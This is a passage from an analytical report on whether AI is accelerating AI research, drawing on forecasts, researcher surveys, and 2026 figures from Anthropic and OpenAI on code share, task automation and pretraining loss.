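The group also returned to its full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. This method assumes that the model is sound and that its more extreme settings happened to be correct. But the model gave that speedup less than a 4 percent chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and have not determined why, so February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler estimates.

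The new dates also rely heavily on one assessment of one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range and AI still accounts for 80 percent of it, AI is speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold, which would be far less surprising.

Karthik Tadepalli, who has also modelled the automation of AI research, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. But in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research doesn't show whether automated researchers could soon master everything else. They might need data from fields where results are slow or hard to judge. This objection doesn't change when AI research would be automated, but it implies a longer wait from then until general AI. Tadepalli also argues that more computing power for experiments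 may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI is contributing less than METR thought, and the trigger is probably further away.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, published a median forecast of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculated that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual take-off in 2018, expects very rapid progress very soon. Many others remained sceptical.

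The group has moved its dates earlier three times in a row since December 2025. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately, so a run like this may mean the group had been reacting too cautiously to new evidence. But three revisions are a small sample, and the one before them moved the dates later.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys collect forecasts from many more people, most of whom have no forecasting model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15 percent of those contacted. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full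 automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| Survey | 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50 percent chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for machine intelligence moved by one year over the first six years, then by thirteen years over the next year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys.

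The gap between the two columns is hard to defend, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues suspect that it comes largely from the wording. They found a similar effect when they asked a single question in two ways. When they asked researchers for the year by which machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving, the answers put it 17 years away. When they named years and asked for probabilities, the answers implied 34 years. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, so it depends partly on the survey's design.

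The same researchers expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by around 2042, about 19 years after their forecast. That task is close to the trigger, and the AI Futures Project now expects AI to do all such research fifteen years before that date.

By 2023, the median researcher expected the trigger much sooner but did not expect a faster take-off. Opinions about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In the survey's wording, the argument was that AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Yet researchers gave only a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an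 80 percent chance within thirty.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them about their reasons. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of those interviewed worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

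Seventeen participants expected AI to go from helping with code to doing research with growing independence. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power as a constraint. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The AI Futures Project similarly separates research taste from coding.

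Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. People inside the companies see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. They also have commercial reasons to exaggerate, and firm believers are more likely to take those jobs. METR's later finding about Anthropic fits the company researchers' view of coding and research. But the counts can't be generalized beyond these 25 people, because Field and colleagues did not choose them at random and found ten of them through professional contacts and recommendations.

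### The record of older predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Both experts and non-experts most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, and the experts' predictions looked much like those that had already failed. People who always give about the same waiting time are probably not responding much to evidence. By contrast, Kokotajlo's expected wait for the Automated Coder fell from about four years to 15 months during the first eight months of 2026. His forecasts are therefore more responsive than the older predictions, though not necessarily more accurate.

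A few forecasters have kept the same date for decades. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts, which came from comparing computers with the brain, have held up surprisingly well. But neither date has arrived, and forecasts that look successful are easy to pick out afterwards.

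Hans Moravec used the same method and got very different dates. In 1988 he expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. If it arrives in 2028, his original forecast will have been 18 years too early and his revision 12 years too late.

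## What AI companies' research in 2026 shows

The newest forecasts of the trigger assume that AI is already speeding up AI research. AI companies are best placed to check this, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published far more of their own figures than before. These figures cover both inputs, such as how much code AI writes, and outputs, such as how well the next model performs.

The shape of the output curve matters most for distinguishing a one-time speedup from self-sustaining acceleration. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady yearly percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency appears as a straight line. If AI doubles the speed of research and then speeds it up no further, the line bends upward once and continues straight. With self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep getting steeper even if companies stopped adding people and chips.

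### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

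The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the rest was still about 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Most of Claude's code therefore added to what people used to write rather than replacing it. Some of it was probably not worth writing until AI made it easy, and Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

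Code is only part of research. In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research and development tasks on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at that level rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. None of the work had reached level 5.

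IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how employees carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The 26 percent is therefore an AI model's judgement of how much of the work AI does, and it doesn't show which tasks delay the others.

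By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26 percent instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate for November was 1.7 times. Reaching that would require AI to make the other tasks about a quarter faster as well, or the automated share to grow to 41 percent. Either is plausible, because AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work by August.

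Two measurements of the share are weak evidence of where it is going. A straight line from 1 percent in March through 26 percent in August reaches 99 percent around November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in April 2027. Both projections assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the fitted trend implies.

OpenAI measured running time instead of tasks. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to a company report that Li and colleagues cite. An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to this total as one that makes a discovery, so the figure doesn't mean that AI did three quarters of the research. OpenAI also found that its staff were running more experiments and delegating more complex tasks, but it cautioned that computing power had grown over the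 same period and that people still had to steer the work.

### From busy engineers to faster progress

Staff estimates are a more direct measure of AI's effect, but they are unreliable. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's employees reported was the median answer in a March poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

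Even an accurate estimate of employees' productivity gains would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic calculated that the gains would have to be roughly ten times as large as those it observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood guesses that making labour five times as fast would be enough, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring labour to be about eight times as fast. So a fourfold gain might nearly double the pace of progress or barely change it.

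Bottlenecks are one reason for a gap between the two. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and employees have produced more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change, which should help with the review backlog. In a retrospective test, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

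### Whether AI can choose the experiments

AI already outperforms people at some well-defined research tasks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These gains depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they are not a reason to expect the same speed-up in training a large model.

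AI's ability to choose what to try is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether that suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the best Claude model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the researcher made a mistake. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

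In April 2026, Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents design all their own experiments on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

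But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage in building a language model. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test set. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities.

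In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released this figure for the company's models back to GPT-3.5 and argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them back into probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
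|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models that OpenAI expects to have further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in ability, and nobody has a formula for predicting which abilities will appear at which loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, progress should have slowed instead.

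The ratio of 7.1 is large partly because the earlier rate was low. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If loss had fallen by 0.05 a year then, the 2026 pace would have been only about three times as fast. The fit also can't show whether the rate is still rising, because it assumes a constant rate on each side of a single bend.

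### Why loss might fall faster without AI researchers

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't need AI to have done any of the research. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, and then used the computing power it had accumulated, loss would fall suddenly after a long flat period, as in a small compute overhang.

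The timing supports this account. A leading model takes months to train, so one that appeared in February or March 2026 depended mostly on research from 2025. AI was helping with code by then but doing very little research by itself. At Anthropic, its share of research tasks at level 4 was still under 1 percent in February. Research done by AI is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the fall, though gw's account could explain that too. Pachocki wrote of a possible avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", which suggests he thinks most of AI's contribution is still to come.

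The way OpenAI measured loss may also have exaggerated the bend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, it could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the flat period look flatter than it was. The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and consists of the company's own code, so a model trained on more code could score better without improving much at anything else. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

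More computing power could also explain the falling loss in OpenAI's chart. The chart plots loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. That would show whether OpenAI's methods had improved or its training runs had only grown, but not whether people or AI had improved the methods.

### Other measures bend at different times

Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's models therefore improved rapidly while their loss stayed flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress did not speed up on the fourth,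 which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed a similar break. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed the hypothesis that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Since the two broader measures showed no similar break, the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss can't mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast.

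The capability trend of Anthropic's models bends upward, but the size of the bend depends on where one places it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two of the company's own estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rose from 15.5 points to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, only a few months later, it rose by a factor of 4.28, because the much stronger Mythos Preview largely determined the slope after the break. Mythos also belonged to a new and larger family of models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), found that a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well.

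In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI doing research caused even this bend. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic's doubling were a new effect of AI doing research, one might expect the field's leading edge to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once, by about twofold. Anthropic may simply have expanded reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

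This is a serious alternative to METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but it also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If reinforcement learning caused the bend, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace or slow down as the gains run out. If AI research caused it, the pace should have risen again after the automated share of tasks grew from 1 to 26 percent.

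One early sign of a further rise came in December, when Anthropic published results for three internal models from August, September and November. The November model had much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But the two estimates for Mythos show that one strong model is not enough to establish a trend.

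### What Anthropic's computing power rules out

Those results came from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in a separate post that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimate this figure.

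McCandlish's figure makes it less likely that Anthropic sped up mainly by building larger models. It also fits an intelligence explosion that needs only better software, since software was already the main source of progress. But better algorithms can come from people, AI, or more chips for experiments. A company could train each model with modest computing power and use far more on experiments to learn how to train it, so the figure is consistent with Tadepalli's suggestion that extra experiments explain much of the acceleration.

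The public record therefore shows a very steep rise in inputs and at least one bend in the trend of outputs at each company. It doesn't show that either company has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Inputs could keep rising without that happening if each additional AI researcher discovered less than the one before, or spent more time waiting for chips. AI could then do most of the work while progress continued at a constant rate.

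### Measurements that would show self-sustaining acceleration

The most direct evidence would be algorithmic efficiency growing at an ever faster rate while a company's research staff and computing power stayed the same. Leading companies are unlikely to hold either constant, so outsiders would have to adjust for growth in both. To do so, they need to know how companies divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments, and chips that run AI systems doing research, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power between developing AI and safety research, but its first figures covered only one week in July.

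A company could also run an experiment in which similar research teams get the same number of chips but different generations of AI, and compare how much each team improves algorithmic efficiency. This would measure how much a more capable model adds to research, which is the number Cunningham and colleagues lacked, and show whether that number had reached their rough threshold.

Companies could also record whether a person or an AI system thought of each improvement. METR has tried this by classifying the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Inside a company, the same approach would show whether AI was inventing new training methods or mostly carrying out people's ideas. Companies would need to weight each improvement by how much it helped, since a thousand small fixes may matter less than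 one new design.

Capability tests would still be necessary, but the existing ones are running out of difficult tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's test, near the limit of what the test could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A test that most models can pass would make progress appear to slow even while it was accelerating.

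Companies would need to publish all these figures often, along with their generation times. If progress comes in large steps, even Li and colleagues' ideal observer recognizes an acceleration only when it is nearly over. An outsider who sees one company's figures once a year, with the most informative parts redacted, would probably recognize it even later.
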